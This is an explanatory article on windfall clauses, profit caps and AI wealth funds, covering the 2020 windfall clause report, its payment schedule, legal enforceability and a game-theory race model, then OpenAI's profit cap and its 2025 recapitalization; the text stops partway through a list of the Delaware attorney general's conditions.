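# Windfall clauses, profit caps and AI wealth funds: sharing the gains of AI while private ownership stays

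## What the plans share and what the dispute is about

Windfall clauses, profit caps, AI wealth funds and universal basic compute are proposals for spreading the wealth that advanced artificial intelligence may create. Most are meant for a future with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the work that people can do. All leave private investors owning all or a large part of AI companies. They differ in whether the public receives money, shares or computing power.

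A windfall clause is a contract that commits an AI firm in advance to donate part of its profits if they become extremely large. A capped-profit company stops paying its investors once their total returns reach a fixed multiple of what they put in. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, took this form in 2019 and has since dropped the cap. An AI wealth fund is a state-owned fund that holds shares in AI companies and pays the returns to citizens. OpenAI proposed one for the United States in 2026. Under universal basic compute, an idea from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, everyone would receive a share of AI computing capacity to use, sell or give away.

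Critics on the left object that these plans distribute income but leave private investors owning and controlling AI, and that they make private ownership seem inevitable. Some defenders reply that sharing the gains is achievable now and doesn't rule out later reform. Other defenders think public ownership would be worse. Much of the dispute depends on what it means to own a company and on a forecast of where the money will go.

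### Why AI could move income from wages to capital

Part of a country's income goes to people for working (the labor share), and part goes to people for owning things such as stocks, buildings and machines (the capital share). *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), the main report on that proposal, ties AI's effect on the split to the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace human labor with automated labor. If the elasticity is below 1, people and machines complement each other and wages rise as automation spreads, but if it is above 1, the labor share falls.

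A standard textbook formula shows how much hangs on that number. Write σ for the elasticity, K for the quantity of machines and L for the quantity of human labor. Then

capital income ÷ labor income = constant × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

Suppose workers receive $60 of every $100 of income and owners $40, and the stock of machines then grows a hundredfold while the number of workers stays the same. If σ is 2, the exponent is one half, so the ratio of owners' income to workers' income rises tenfold and owners take about $87 of every $100. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio falls to a hundredth of what it was and owners take less than $1.

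Workers' pay can rise even as their share of output falls. In the first of those cases, output grows enough to more than make up for the smaller share. Wages come under threat when a machine can do a person's whole job, because an employer then has little reason to pay a worker more than the machine costs to run. O'Keefe and colleagues call this condition "unemployability", since retraining would not help a person whom AI can outperform at every productive task.

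Whether a larger capital share makes a society more unequal depends on who owns the capital. *The Windfall Clause*, a shorter conference paper by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), points out that few people own much of it. The 2020 report adds that AI may favor a handful of very large firms. Serving one more customer costs such a firm little, and a system that can apply what it learns in one field to another gives its owner a reason to operate in many fields. But the report also notes that if skills transfer badly between fields, each industry might end up with its own dominant firm, and no company would dominate across industries. Its case for the clause needs only a real chance of lasting job losses, since a firm that never earns a windfall never owes much.

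Heads of AI companies and their backers share a forecast that AI will shift power from labor to capital. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman expected "even more power" to shift this way and most people to end up worse off unless policy adapted. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and early OpenAI investor, told Fortune (2026) that the balance between labor and capital would tilt dramatically, and has argued that AI could automate 80% of current jobs by 2030. OpenAI's own policy paper, as The Decoder reported, warns that gains may "concentrate within a small number of firms like OpenAI". The warning is candid, though a company that needs investors also has reasons to forecast enormous profits for itself. The dispute over the plans is about what should happen if the forecast comes true.

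### Ownership as a bundle of rights

Lawyers usually treat ownership as a bundle of separate rights and duties, although everyday speech treats it as a single thing. The classic list comes from the 1961 essay "Ownership" by the Oxford jurist A. M. Honoré. The *Editorial introduction to 'Ownership' by A. M. Honoré (1961)* (2012) describes him as internationally known for his work on the subject. Honoré counted eleven elements of full ownership, including the rights to possess a thing, use it, manage it, draw income from it, and sell or destroy it. Owners can also leave the thing to their heirs, must not use it harmfully, and may lose it to their creditors. Under the last element, the residuary one, a right that someone else holds over the thing returns to the owner when it ends, as a tenant's right does when the lease runs out.

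Different people can hold different elements of ownership. For example, a trustee manages a family's investments but may not keep the dividends, which go to a child who has no say over the investments. Owning a company consists mostly of income rights (the claim to dividends, profits and sale proceeds), control rights (the power to vote, appoint directors and decide what the firm does) and the right to sell one's shares.

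An imaginary AI firm has 100 shares. Its founder holds 60 and outside investors hold 40. Each share carries one vote, and the firm pays out its whole profit of $1,000 a year as dividends, $10 a share. The table compares some ways of giving the public part of that money.

| Arrangement | Public's income | Founder's income | Founder's votes | Public's votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | $0 | $600 | 60% | 0% |
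| The firm signs a contract to donate half its profit | $500 | $300 | 60% | 0% |
| The firm issues 25 new shares without votes to a public fund | $200 | $480 | 60% | 0% |
| The firm issues 25 new shares with votes to a public fund | $200 | $480 | 48% | 20% |
| The firm issues 150 new shares with votes to a public fund | $600 | $240 | 24% | 60% |

The donation contract gives the public $500, two and a half times what a fund with 25 shares receives, but no votes. Even if the donation rose to 90%, the founder could still choose the directors, merge the firm, or decide which products to release. The new shares dilute existing holdings by spreading the same profit over more shares, so each existing holder has a smaller percentage. Whether they also shift control depends on how many there are and whether they carry votes. If the fund gets 25 voting shares, the founder loses an outright majority,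 but the founder and investors together can still outvote the fund four to one.

Income and control can be separated, but whoever controls a firm still influences how much profit there is to share. A founder in control could approve lavish salaries, or spend the year's earnings on new data centers and report no profit. O'Keefe and colleagues warn in their 2020 report that a badly drafted clause could tempt firms into "unnecessary capital expenditures". A public that holds only a claim to income has to rely on a well-drafted contract to limit such moves, and on a court to enforce it.

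Owners lose some of the value of their shares under these plans. If half the profit goes elsewhere, each share in the imaginary firm yields $5 instead of $10, and a buyer would pay roughly half as much for it. A defender can argue that a large enough donation leaves so little of ownership that there is not much to object to. But owners would still keep their control rights, which matter most to critics who care mainly about who directs the technology.

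### Redistribution, predistribution and social ownership

Redistribution moves income after people have received it from the market, as when a government taxes a founder's dividends and sends the money to households. Predistribution changes who owns income-earning assets beforehand, so that households or a public fund receive the dividends directly. Under social ownership, the public, the workers or an organization bound to a set purpose owns the firm instead of private investors.

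A wealth fund is predistribution. A windfall clause is closer to redistribution by private contract, although the money leaves before it reaches shareholders. A profit cap fits neither category well, because it lets investors keep their shares but limits in advance what those shares can earn. Universal basic compute would give people the use of a productive asset without changing who owns the data center. Predistribution can also gradually become social ownership. In the table, the fund makes that change somewhere between 25 and 150 voting shares, and at 101 it could outvote all other shareholders combined.

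Arguments for sharing the money do not automatically support sharing control. *Democratising AI* (2023), a paper on the different meanings of that phrase, treats the distribution of profits as a goal in its own right and describes the windfall clause as a "middle-ground approach". Its reasons include easing the effects of job losses and keeping the gap between leading and lagging nations from widening. Income alone could serve both purposes. The paper also presents sharing as compensation, because companies train generative AI on material that people produced over centuries. This argument could also support shared ownership, since people who contributed to an asset, rather than only being harmed by it, can plausibly ask for a part of the asset itself.

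A plan is property-preserving if it changes who receives income from AI firms but leaves private investors owning and controlling them. In the table, the donation contract and the fund with non-voting shares are property-preserving, but the fund with 150 voting shares is not. Anyone can classify a plan from its terms without judging whether private ownership is good.

### What "naturalizing" means

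The second half of the left's complaint concerns belief. To naturalize a social arrangement is to present it as a fixed fact when people could change it. The idea goes back to Marx's *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847), a polemic against the French socialist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon. Marx complained that economists regarded feudal institutions as artificial and those of their own society as natural, much as theologians regard every religion but their own as a human invention. On this view, private capital has no beginning and no possible end: "there has been history, but there is no longer any."

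In the same chapter, Marx describes a "philanthropic school" of economists who deplored poverty, wanted to keep the existing economic relations without the conflict they produce, and hoped "to turn all men into bourgeois". Today's critics could use the passage almost unchanged against a plan to make every citizen a shareholder.

The newer term "capitalist realism" often appears alongside "naturalizing." In *Capitalist Realism* (2009), Fisher gave this name to a widespread sense that capitalism is the only workable system and that people can no longer even imagine a coherent alternative. The term describes the mood of a whole culture, whereas naturalizing is something a particular text or policy may do. An LSE essay (2017) argued that the situation Fisher described had already changed.

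A plan that keeps private ownership need not treat it as natural, and the windfall clause's own literature makes that charge harder to prove. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote in 2019 that taxation "might be overall preferable" to their clause, and in 2020 that they thoroughly supported public solutions. Neither statement treats private profit as untouchable. A critic could find stronger evidence in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020). O'Keefe, the lead author, conceded there that private companies may not suit the common good very well, and attributed this to "the roles of corporations in our society" rather than greed. The remark takes those roles as the setting in which a plan has to work, though calling them roles leaves room for society to change them.

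The charge has a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker form is that a plan's advocates leave ownership out of the discussion, which a reader can check against what they wrote. The stronger form is that the plan, once in force, would make people less willing to challenge private ownership. Testing that requires evidence of how people behave after the payments begin.

### Where the plans came from

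The windfall clause began among philosophers. In 2005 Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which counts longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority of our time, among the ideas it helped originate. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) proposed a "common good principle": people should develop superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. One way for a company to honor the principle was to adopt a windfall clause, under which shareholders would keep all profits up to a very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, and the rest would go to humanity at large. Bostrom thought the promise would cost a firm almost nothing to make, since hardly any firm would ever reach the ceiling, and suggested that governments might later write the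 principle into laws and treaties.

The idea then stalled because nobody at the institute knew whether company directors' duties to shareholders allowed a promise to give away so much. O'Keefe arrived as an intern in the summer of 2018, studied the question and concluded that American corporate law permits such a promise. The report followed in 2020, and the institute closed in April 2024. This history helps to explain the clause's priorities. People who worry about humanity's whole future tend to ask whether the arrival of AGI goes well for everyone, and may regard who owns the shares as a detail of how that is achieved.

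The other plans came from the heads of companies, chiefly OpenAI. Altman's 2021 essay proposed taxing companies and land and distributing the proceeds. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) opened by saying that "incremental policy updates won't be enough" on the way to superintelligence. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* advised readers to suspect self-interest in anything Big Tech proposes, but judged the paper more comprehensive than anything public officials had produced. The philosophers also had ties to OpenAI, which helped fund the 2020 report and employed O'Keefe by the time it appeared.

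A plan's terms are a better guide to its quality than its origin, though an incomplete one. Four questions identify the terms that matter most.

The plans differ in who would get the income. The windfall clause is meant to benefit humanity as a whole, while OpenAI's proposed fund would, according to Fortune, pay its returns to American citizens, so most of the world's people would receive no dividend from it.

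A plan may give the public a majority of the votes in an AI firm, a minority that the other owners can outvote, or no votes.

The plans differ in who can undo them. The parties to a contract can renegotiate it, a company can rewrite its charter if its directors and shareholders agree, and a legislature can repeal a law it passed.

Who holds the title matters because of Honoré's residuary element of ownership. If a donation contract expires or a payment scheme collapses, the right to the income goes back to whoever owns the shares.

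## The windfall clause

### Who pays, who receives and when

A windfall clause is a contract between a signatory and a distributor. The signatory is a firm that builds or uses AI and might one day earn enormous profits from it. The distributor is a separate body that receives the firm's payments and spends them for the good of humanity. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote their 2020 report with private companies in mind, though they allow that a university or a nation could sign too. Signing is voluntary, and the plan relies on firms signing before any of them has a serious prospect of earning such profits.

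Payment depends on the firm's yearly profit before income tax as a share of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. The profit figure comes from the firm's accounts, and a body such as the World Bank would supply the estimate of GWP. Profits of 1% of GWP or more count as a windfall. In their shorter 2019 paper, O'Keefe and colleagues had defined a windfall as profit that a firm could not earn without a fundamental breakthrough in AI. With the ratio, no one has to establish where the profit came from, so an oil company that signed would owe money on the same terms as an AI lab.

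The 2020 report suggests that a firm might sign to win over customers, attract researchers and calm politicians. It cites a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one, though a promise about distant profits seems unlikely to lower an AI lab's wages by as much. The political motive has a precedent. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, fearing criticism and nationalization, it offered the colonial government a check for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

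### The schedule of payments

The windfall function sets how much a signatory owes at each level of profit. The version in the 2020 report is only an illustration. It works like income tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the profit within its bracket.

| Slice of yearly profit, as a share of GWP | Share of that slice the firm donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
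| Above 10% | 50% |

When the report came out, Saudi Aramco was the only company whose profits exceeded the first bracket. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06% of GWP, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no firm in history that had reached 1%.

In the worked example, a firm earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the OECD estimates that gross world product will be $268 trillion (both figures in 2010 dollars). The firm owes nothing on its first $268 billion. It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of its profit.

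A firm that earned 20% of GWP would owe much more, 6.809% of GWP, or about 34% of its profit. It would pay nothing on the first 0.1% of GWP, 0.009% of GWP on the slice from 0.1% to 1%, 1.8% of GWP on the slice from 1% to 10%, and 5% of GWP on the rest. When profit exceeds 10% of GWP, the bill equals half the profit minus 3.191% of GWP, so the firm always keeps more than half. Even a firm whose profit equaled all of GWP would owe 46.8% of it.

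These shares are before tax. At the current US federal rate of 21%, with a deduction for donations normally capped at 10% of taxable income, the firm earning 20% of GWP would keep about 47% of its profit. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a critique from March 2023, notes that if governments raised corporate taxes steeply after AGI arrived, taxes and donations together could exceed 100% of profit. Measuring profit after tax would remove the problem.

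The design has six aims. Outsiders should be able to check easily what a firm owes (transparency), and the amount should depend on the size of the world economy (scale-sensitivity), since a trillion dollars of profit will mean less in 2060 than it does now. Payments should be large enough to help with the problems that AI causes (adequacy). Small payments should start before the windfall does (pre-windfall commitment), which is the purpose of the 1% bracket. A firm that has paid for years cannot easily argue in court that it never meant the contract seriously, and the distributor gains experience while little is at stake. The firm should always gain by earning more (incentive alignment), and it does, because no bracket takes all of an extra dollar. Finally, signing should not leave a firm too weak to compete with rivals that have not signed (competitiveness).

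Adequacy conflicts with the last two aims. Bostrom's trillion-dollar ceiling would have raised $4 trillion from the firm in the worked example instead of $488 billion, but a firm at the ceiling would have no reason to earn another dollar. A commenter on an introductory post by Strad (2025) rejected the compromise, calling the schedule "way too mild" and a top rate of 50% far too low.

### What the promise costs when a firm signs

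O'Keefe and colleagues estimate what the clause would have cost a firm that signed in 2019. They assume the firm has a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit by 2060 and would then owe $488.12 billion every year forever. They discount the payments by 10% a year, because money due later is worth less today, which makes the whole stream worth $64.9 billion in 2019. A 1% chance of owing it therefore costs $649 million. For comparison, Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away about $414 million in the same 2010 dollars.

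The calculation slightly understates the clause's cost because it multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay, while the usual way to discount at 10% is to divide by 1.1. The usual method gives a cost of about $1.08 billion, which a large technology company could still afford.

The other assumptions matter far more. If the payments start in ten years instead of 41, and the firm has a 20% chance of owing them, the cost at signing is about $414 billion. The paper acknowledges that the promise becomes more expensive as a windfall becomes nearer and more likely, and calls the project time-sensitive for that reason. An AI company that tells its investors to expect AGI within a few years can hardly value the promise as if a windfall had a 1% chance of happening and were four decades away.

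### Whether American directors may sign

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that directors may make such a promise under the law of Delaware, where many of the largest American companies are incorporated. Delaware courts rarely second-guess directors' business decisions, a principle called the business judgment rule, and they accept charitable gifts of a reasonable size. They use the federal tax code's 10% limit on charitable deductions as a guide to what is reasonable. In *Sullivan v. Hammer*, the only Delaware case on the point, the court allowed a gift to a museum that the parties valued at anywhere from 7% to 17% of the company's net income.

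A donation of 34% of profits would far exceed that. *The Windfall Clause* replies that a court should judge a decision by what the directors could expect when they made it. Its analogy is the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was valued at only $100 million. He exercised them in 2012 and 2013 and gained more than $5.3 billion. That would be absurd pay for running a $100 million company, but the options were worth little when the board granted them.

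A shareholder who first objects when the windfall arrives would probably also be too late to sue. Shareholders generally have three years to sue over a breach of directors' duties, and Delaware courts count from the signing of a contract, not from each payment under it. Even a shareholder who sued in time and won might not stop the payments, because courts are reluctant to cancel the contract rights of an outsider who did nothing wrong.

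These arguments are persuasive for a firm that signs while a windfall looks remote, but weaker for one that already forecasts a windfall, since the expected cost is then no longer small. No court has ruled on such a contract, and the authors concede that a judge might depart from precedent. They also looked at China, where company law requires firms to "bear social responsibilities", but the provision is not enforceable and the authors are not experts in Chinese law.

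### Who would distribute the money

The 2020 report leaves the choice of distributor open and sketches three possibilities.

Under the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund, experts in fields such as public health and economics would make grants to the projects that do the most good per dollar. So much money would attract pressure from governments, so the proposed safeguards include recruiting managers from different countries, keeping their votes anonymous and limiting what any one country can receive. The fund's charter would also give an outside party the right to sue managers who strayed from its purpose, an idea borrowed from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne.

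The Windfall Trust would make every living person, or every adult, an equal beneficiary. The $488 billion of the worked example would come to about $49 per person per year in a world of ten billion people. The firm earning 20% of GWP would provide about $1,800 each. So the trust could replace lost wages only if profits went far beyond the level that first counts as a windfall, or if several firms paid at once. The proposal adds that the trust might buy the firm or its assets. It presents this as a benefit to investors, who would get some of the money back, but it is also a way for humanity as a whole to end up owning an AI company.

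The AI for Good Fund would pay for teams that use AI to advance the United Nations' development goals, with one team for health, another for infrastructure and so on. Governments, AI firms, development experts and elected representatives would share the seats on its oversight body.

Equal cash payments are the simplest plan to understand and the hardest for a manager to abuse. But *The Windfall Clause* argues against paying out the whole windfall in cash, citing the charity evaluator GiveWell's finding that malaria prevention is more cost-effective than cash grants.

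Critics doubt that the distributor would be independent. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that a firm's managers would in practice choose where the money goes. A chief executive who owns 10% of a firm would have 10% of the profits to spend without a clause. If a clause claimed half the profits, they would keep 5% and direct another 50% to causes of their choice, including political ones. That may be a better deal for someone who already has more money than they can spend. One reader objected that all the systems in the 2020 report put the money in an outside body. The critic replied that managers would still have great discretion in setting up that body, and proposed that all firms name the same beneficiaries in advance.

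### Paying in shares

Investors would prefer an AI firm that has not promised half of its largest profits to charity. Signatories might then raise less money and lose to less public-spirited rivals. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest payment in shares as a possible remedy. The firm would give the distributor stock, or bonds that turn into stock if a windfall arrives, and could still sell new shares with a better claim to the profits than the distributor's. The distributor's shares would carry no votes, so the clause would not change who controls the AI.

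A former equity analyst who posts as Larks argued against this idea in the comments on *FHI Report*, the authors' summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. A company that owes $1 billion in cash can raise it by selling new stock, and a company that owes $1 billion in stock can cancel the effect by buying back the same amount, so investors lose the same either way. Exempting all shares issued after the signing would protect new investors, but it would also defeat the clause. Founders could sign when the company was new, sell exempt shares for years until the original ones made up 1% of the company, and then buy those back.

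O'Keefe replied that the best option was probably to issue "super-junior equity" at signing and have a trust hold it. These shares rank behind all others, so they are worth little at first. The arrangement makes the promise harder to escape, because the trust already owns its claim when the windfall arrives. But it doesn't answer the point about investors, because any claim on future profits lowers the value of everyone else's. Bridge notes in *New Sequence—Towards a worldwide, watertight Windfall Clause* that in Delaware it may also need the shareholders' consent, because the company has to amend its charter to create a new class of stock.

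Larks also worried that the clause would reduce investment. A project that returns 20% before tax returns only 5% if a quarter of the profit goes to tax and half is owed under the clause, which is too little to justify the risk. That example uses the top bracket, which no firm has come close to reaching. In the 20% bracket, the same project would return 11%. O'Keefe accepted that the clause would discourage some innovation but thought its benefits probably outweighed the loss.

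### Ways around the contract

The simplest way to evade the clause would be to book the profits in a subsidiary that never signed it. The contract can prevent this by binding the parent company and counting the whole group's profits, wherever it earns them. Paying the money out as dividends before the payment is due would be illegal, because a company has to allow for its debts first. The forum commenter Will Greenman suggested to Bridge that a firm could also overpay its shareholders for assets they own. Bridge thought a court would recognize this as plain bad faith.

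Selling the AI system to a firm that has not signed is harder to rule out, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that such a sale would not benefit shareholders. Suppose a system is worth $3 trillion to its owner and two-thirds of that would go to the distributor, leaving $1 trillion for shareholders. The clause also applies to the sale price, so if the firm sells the system for less than $3 trillion, shareholders receive less than $1 trillion.

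That reasoning assumes the same rate on the sale price as on later profits, but the rates can be very different under the report's schedule. If a firm with no other profits sold its system early for $2 trillion in the $268 trillion economy, its profit that year would be under 1% of GWP and it would owe about $17 billion. The buyer, which never signed, could then earn $5 trillion a year without owing the $488 billion a year that a signatory would.

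### What a court could do about a breach

Even an airtight contract needs a court that will enforce it. In *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, Bridge, then a law student, examined what English courts could offer a distributor if a signatory broke the agreement, and found two main remedies, both weak.

The usual remedy is damages, money to make up for the loss. English judges estimate the chance that a loss would have occurred, but award nothing if that chance was "remote speculation". A claim that a company was about to earn more than 1% of the world's output might look like speculation until it came true. The other remedy is an order to carry out the contract, called specific performance. Courts grant it sparingly. They refuse if the distributor gave nothing in return for the promise, or if the order would force the firm to break a contract with a third party that acted in good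 faith. So if the firm sold the system to an innocent buyer, the sale itself would rule out this remedy.

Bridge concludes that a well-advised firm would often do better to break the promise. A firm that keeps it pays 10% of its profits for certain, while a firm that breaks it and has a 30% chance of having to pay in full expects to lose 3% plus legal fees. Bridge admits that the calculation leaves out reputation. It also applies mainly to a firm that acts before the windfall arrives, because a judge can't call the profits speculative once they are in the accounts.

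O'Keefe advised Bridge on the post and proposed one of its remedies, a term in which both sides agree from the start that a windfall is not remote speculation. Bridge thought an English court would more likely than not strike it out as a penalty. O'Keefe also raised the English law that lets courts undo transfers meant to cheat creditors. That law applies only when the buyer paid significantly less than the asset was worth, which again raises the problem of proving what an unfinished AI system is worth. Bridge also suggested letting a panel of experts set the damages, and promising a unique class of shares, because courts are more willing to order the handover of something that money can't replace.

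The AI safety researcher Jan Leike raised a broader worry in 2020, in a critique that O'Keefe later posted as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*. Leike wrote that a firm with $11 trillion in yearly profits could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape a single year's payment, while the people drafting the clause today might have $10 million at most, so the contract would have to survive an opponent with a million times the budget. For comparison, Leike cited the "McLibel" case, in which McDonald's reportedly spent several million dollars suing two activists, who spent about £30,000 and lost. The spending ratio in that case was less than a thousand to one.

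Leike's figure is too high for the 2020 schedule, under which a firm with $11 trillion in profits in the $268 trillion economy would owe about $1.7 trillion, but the imbalance would still be enormous. One reader of the post answered that legal spending has diminishing returns, because after the first few hundred excellent lawyers, the evidence and the judge matter more than another billion dollars. That seems right about arguments in court, but a firm this rich could also bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers, which O'Keefe and colleagues list among the dangers. They suggest that the signatory should pay the distributor's legal fees and that the distributor should own part of the firm and have access to any AI that would give the firm an edge in litigation. O'Keefe has since added that the contract should name one recipient, or a few, with the means to sue, because billions of separate beneficiaries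 could never organize a lawsuit. None of this would restrain a company that had become stronger than the courts, and O'Keefe and colleagues do not claim that it would.

### Whether competing firms would join

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) use game theory to argue that a firm might want to sign a windfall clause even if it expects to win the race to advanced AI and have to share its profits, because the clause would make the race less dangerous.

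They start from an older model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Several firms compete to build a transformative AI system, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is then the probability that the world avoids a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing. How much a firm cuts corners depends on its "enmity", which measures how bad a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, losing is half as bad as catastrophe. When all firms know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety is

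safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

where the lead is the gap in capability between the best firm and the runner-up. Close races between bitter rivals are the most dangerous.

A windfall clause makes losing less painful, because part of the winner's prize goes to causes that the losers also value. Write e for enmity, τ for the share of the prize that firms pledge, and d for "donation enmity", which measures how bad it is, compared with a disaster, for the money to go to the chosen causes. Firms then behave as if their enmity were only

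e × (1 − τ) ÷ (1 − τd)

Suppose e is 0.5, the lead is 0.2 and d is 0.2, which means firms like the chosen causes fairly well. The formulas give the results below, where a payoff of 1 means winning safely and keeping the whole prize.

| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.40 |
| 10% | 56% | 0.43 |
| 34% | 44% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 28% | 0.65 |
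| 65% | about 0% | 0.87 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.80 |

The leader does best by giving away about 65% of the prize, because a likely smaller prize is worth more than an unlikely large one. But the shares owed in the 2020 report's examples, about 10% at a $5 trillion profit and 34% at a profit equal to 20% of GWP, leave the chance of disaster high. A clause mild enough to keep firms competitive, as that report intends, would do little for safety in this model.

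Bova and colleagues look separately at firms that sign early, before anyone knows who is ahead. In their typical case, with two firms and an enmity of 0.5, both gain on average from pledging the entire prize if donation enmity is at most about 0.4. This range of donation enmity widens with more competitors, closer capabilities or higher enmity, so the incentive to sign is strongest in the most dangerous races. They also conclude that firms would rarely regret signing once they learned each other's capabilities.

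That last conclusion is doubtful. The paper's equations show that a leader whose lead is at least as large as its enmity is already fully safe without a clause, so signing only costs it money. In the typical case, where capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 2, the leader is that far ahead about 56% of the time, and the firm about to win would then prefer to drop the clause.

The paper also depends on some strong assumptions. It assumes that there is only one winner, that no firm can earn a windfall without risking disaster, and that the winner always pays. The clause takes effect only if every competitor has signed, so one holdout, perhaps in another country, would void it. The paper also assumes that all firms feel the same way about the donations. That assumption would fail if, as the 2023 critique expects, the winner's chief executive picked the causes. The losers might then hate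 the donations almost as much as a disaster, and as d approaches 1 the clause stops improving safety. The model still gives good reason to think that sharing the prize can reduce the pressure to cut corners, but it leaves open whether real firms would sign.

### What became of the proposal

No AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause. According to the 2023 critique, no firm was known to have set up a legally binding trust under a windfall clause or anything similar, and Strad, writing in late 2025, still treated the clause as an idea that might never take effect. This evidence is thin, and neither source covers 2026. A firm could have signed privately, but it would have given up the publicity that is one of the main reasons to sign. The legal work has also stalled. Bridge planned to test the clause in seven jurisdictions, including England and Singapore, but shelved the project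 in 2023.

The Windfall Trust has continued without the contract that was supposed to fund it. In a talk for the Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* page, Anna Yelizarova described it much as the 2020 report had, as a body that would manage windfall money belonging to all of humanity. It would pay a basic income to the poorest people first, then raise the minimum income from there. The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes the aim as a global safety net against joblessness caused by AI. By 2026 the trust was a nonprofit that published articles and a newsletter by Deric Cheng on guiding society through the economic transition to AI.

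OpenAI wrote a mechanism related to the clause, a cap on investors' returns, into its legal structure in 2019. O'Keefe and colleagues later listed such a cap among the possible variants of their schedule.

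## OpenAI's profit cap and its removal

OpenAI adopted its profit cap to raise money. It had been a nonprofit since 2015, and by March 2019 it expected to spend billions of dollars on computing power and staff. OpenAI (2019) announced that investors and employees would hold stakes in a new company, OpenAI LP, which the nonprofit would control. Their returns would be capped, and any profit beyond the cap would belong to the nonprofit.

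The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment. In an example TechCrunch gave at the time, someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $5 billion, the other $4 billion would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated the limit with each investor and expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds, as the company made progress.

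Only a minority of the nonprofit's board could hold stakes in the company, and those who did could not vote on payouts to investors. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their money.

On paper, this arrangement went further than most plans for sharing AI wealth. In Honoré's terms, the nonprofit held the residuary right, because each investor's claim ended at the cap. Investors were a little like lenders, except that they could receive as much as 100 times what they put in. The nonprofit, which had a public purpose, controlled the company and was entitled to the remaining profits, which comes close to social ownership.

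OpenAI left itself room to change the arrangement. It said it was committed "legally and personally" to its mission, but wrote of the structure that "we may update our implementation as the world changes."

### When the cap would start to matter

A hundredfold return is rare. Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, compared it to the return on an exceptionally good early investment, and some observers doubted that a cap that high would make OpenAI any different from other AI startups.

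If OpenAI was worth $3 billion when the first investors bought in, their stakes would reach the cap of 100 times their investment once the company was worth $300 billion, or $600 billion if new shares had halved their percentage by then. Investors valued OpenAI at about $300 billion in the spring of 2025 and $500 billion that October, so the cap was starting to matter to the earliest investors around the year OpenAI removed it. For someone who invested at the $300 billion valuation, a cap of 100 times would have mattered only once OpenAI was worth $30 trillion.

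OpenAI had already loosened the limit by then. The Economist reported in 2023 that, after a rule change, the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the original investment would reach about 1,540 times after fifteen years, and a stake would get closer to the cap only if it grew by more than 20% a year.

The nonprofit seems to have received little or nothing from the cap while it lasted. It started 2025 with about $14 million on hand, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

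### The exchange of October 2025

OpenAI's first plan for a new structure would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024. After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed the company, it announced in 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

OpenAI completed a different plan on October 28, 2025. It was a recapitalization, in which people and organizations with claims on a company exchange them for new ones. The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company that must pursue a stated public purpose and consider more than its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, everyone with a stake now owns "the same type of traditional stock", which has no upper limit on returns.

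The Foundation received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early backer, received about 27%, which Fortune (2025) valued at $135 billion. Other investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47%.

The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to acquire more shares later at a set price. It pays out only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years, which would value the company at over $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. The higher the price at that point, the more shares the Foundation gets. OpenAI describes the possible gain only as "significant additional equity". It also says the Foundation is "positioned to be the single largest long-term beneficiary" of its success. Microsoft started with a slightly larger stake, so this depends on the warrant paying out or on Microsoft's stake shrinking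 faster than the Foundation's.

### What the attorneys general obtained

Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit. OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, so Jennings was in effect acting for everyone. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists what she secured in return for not objecting:

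- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
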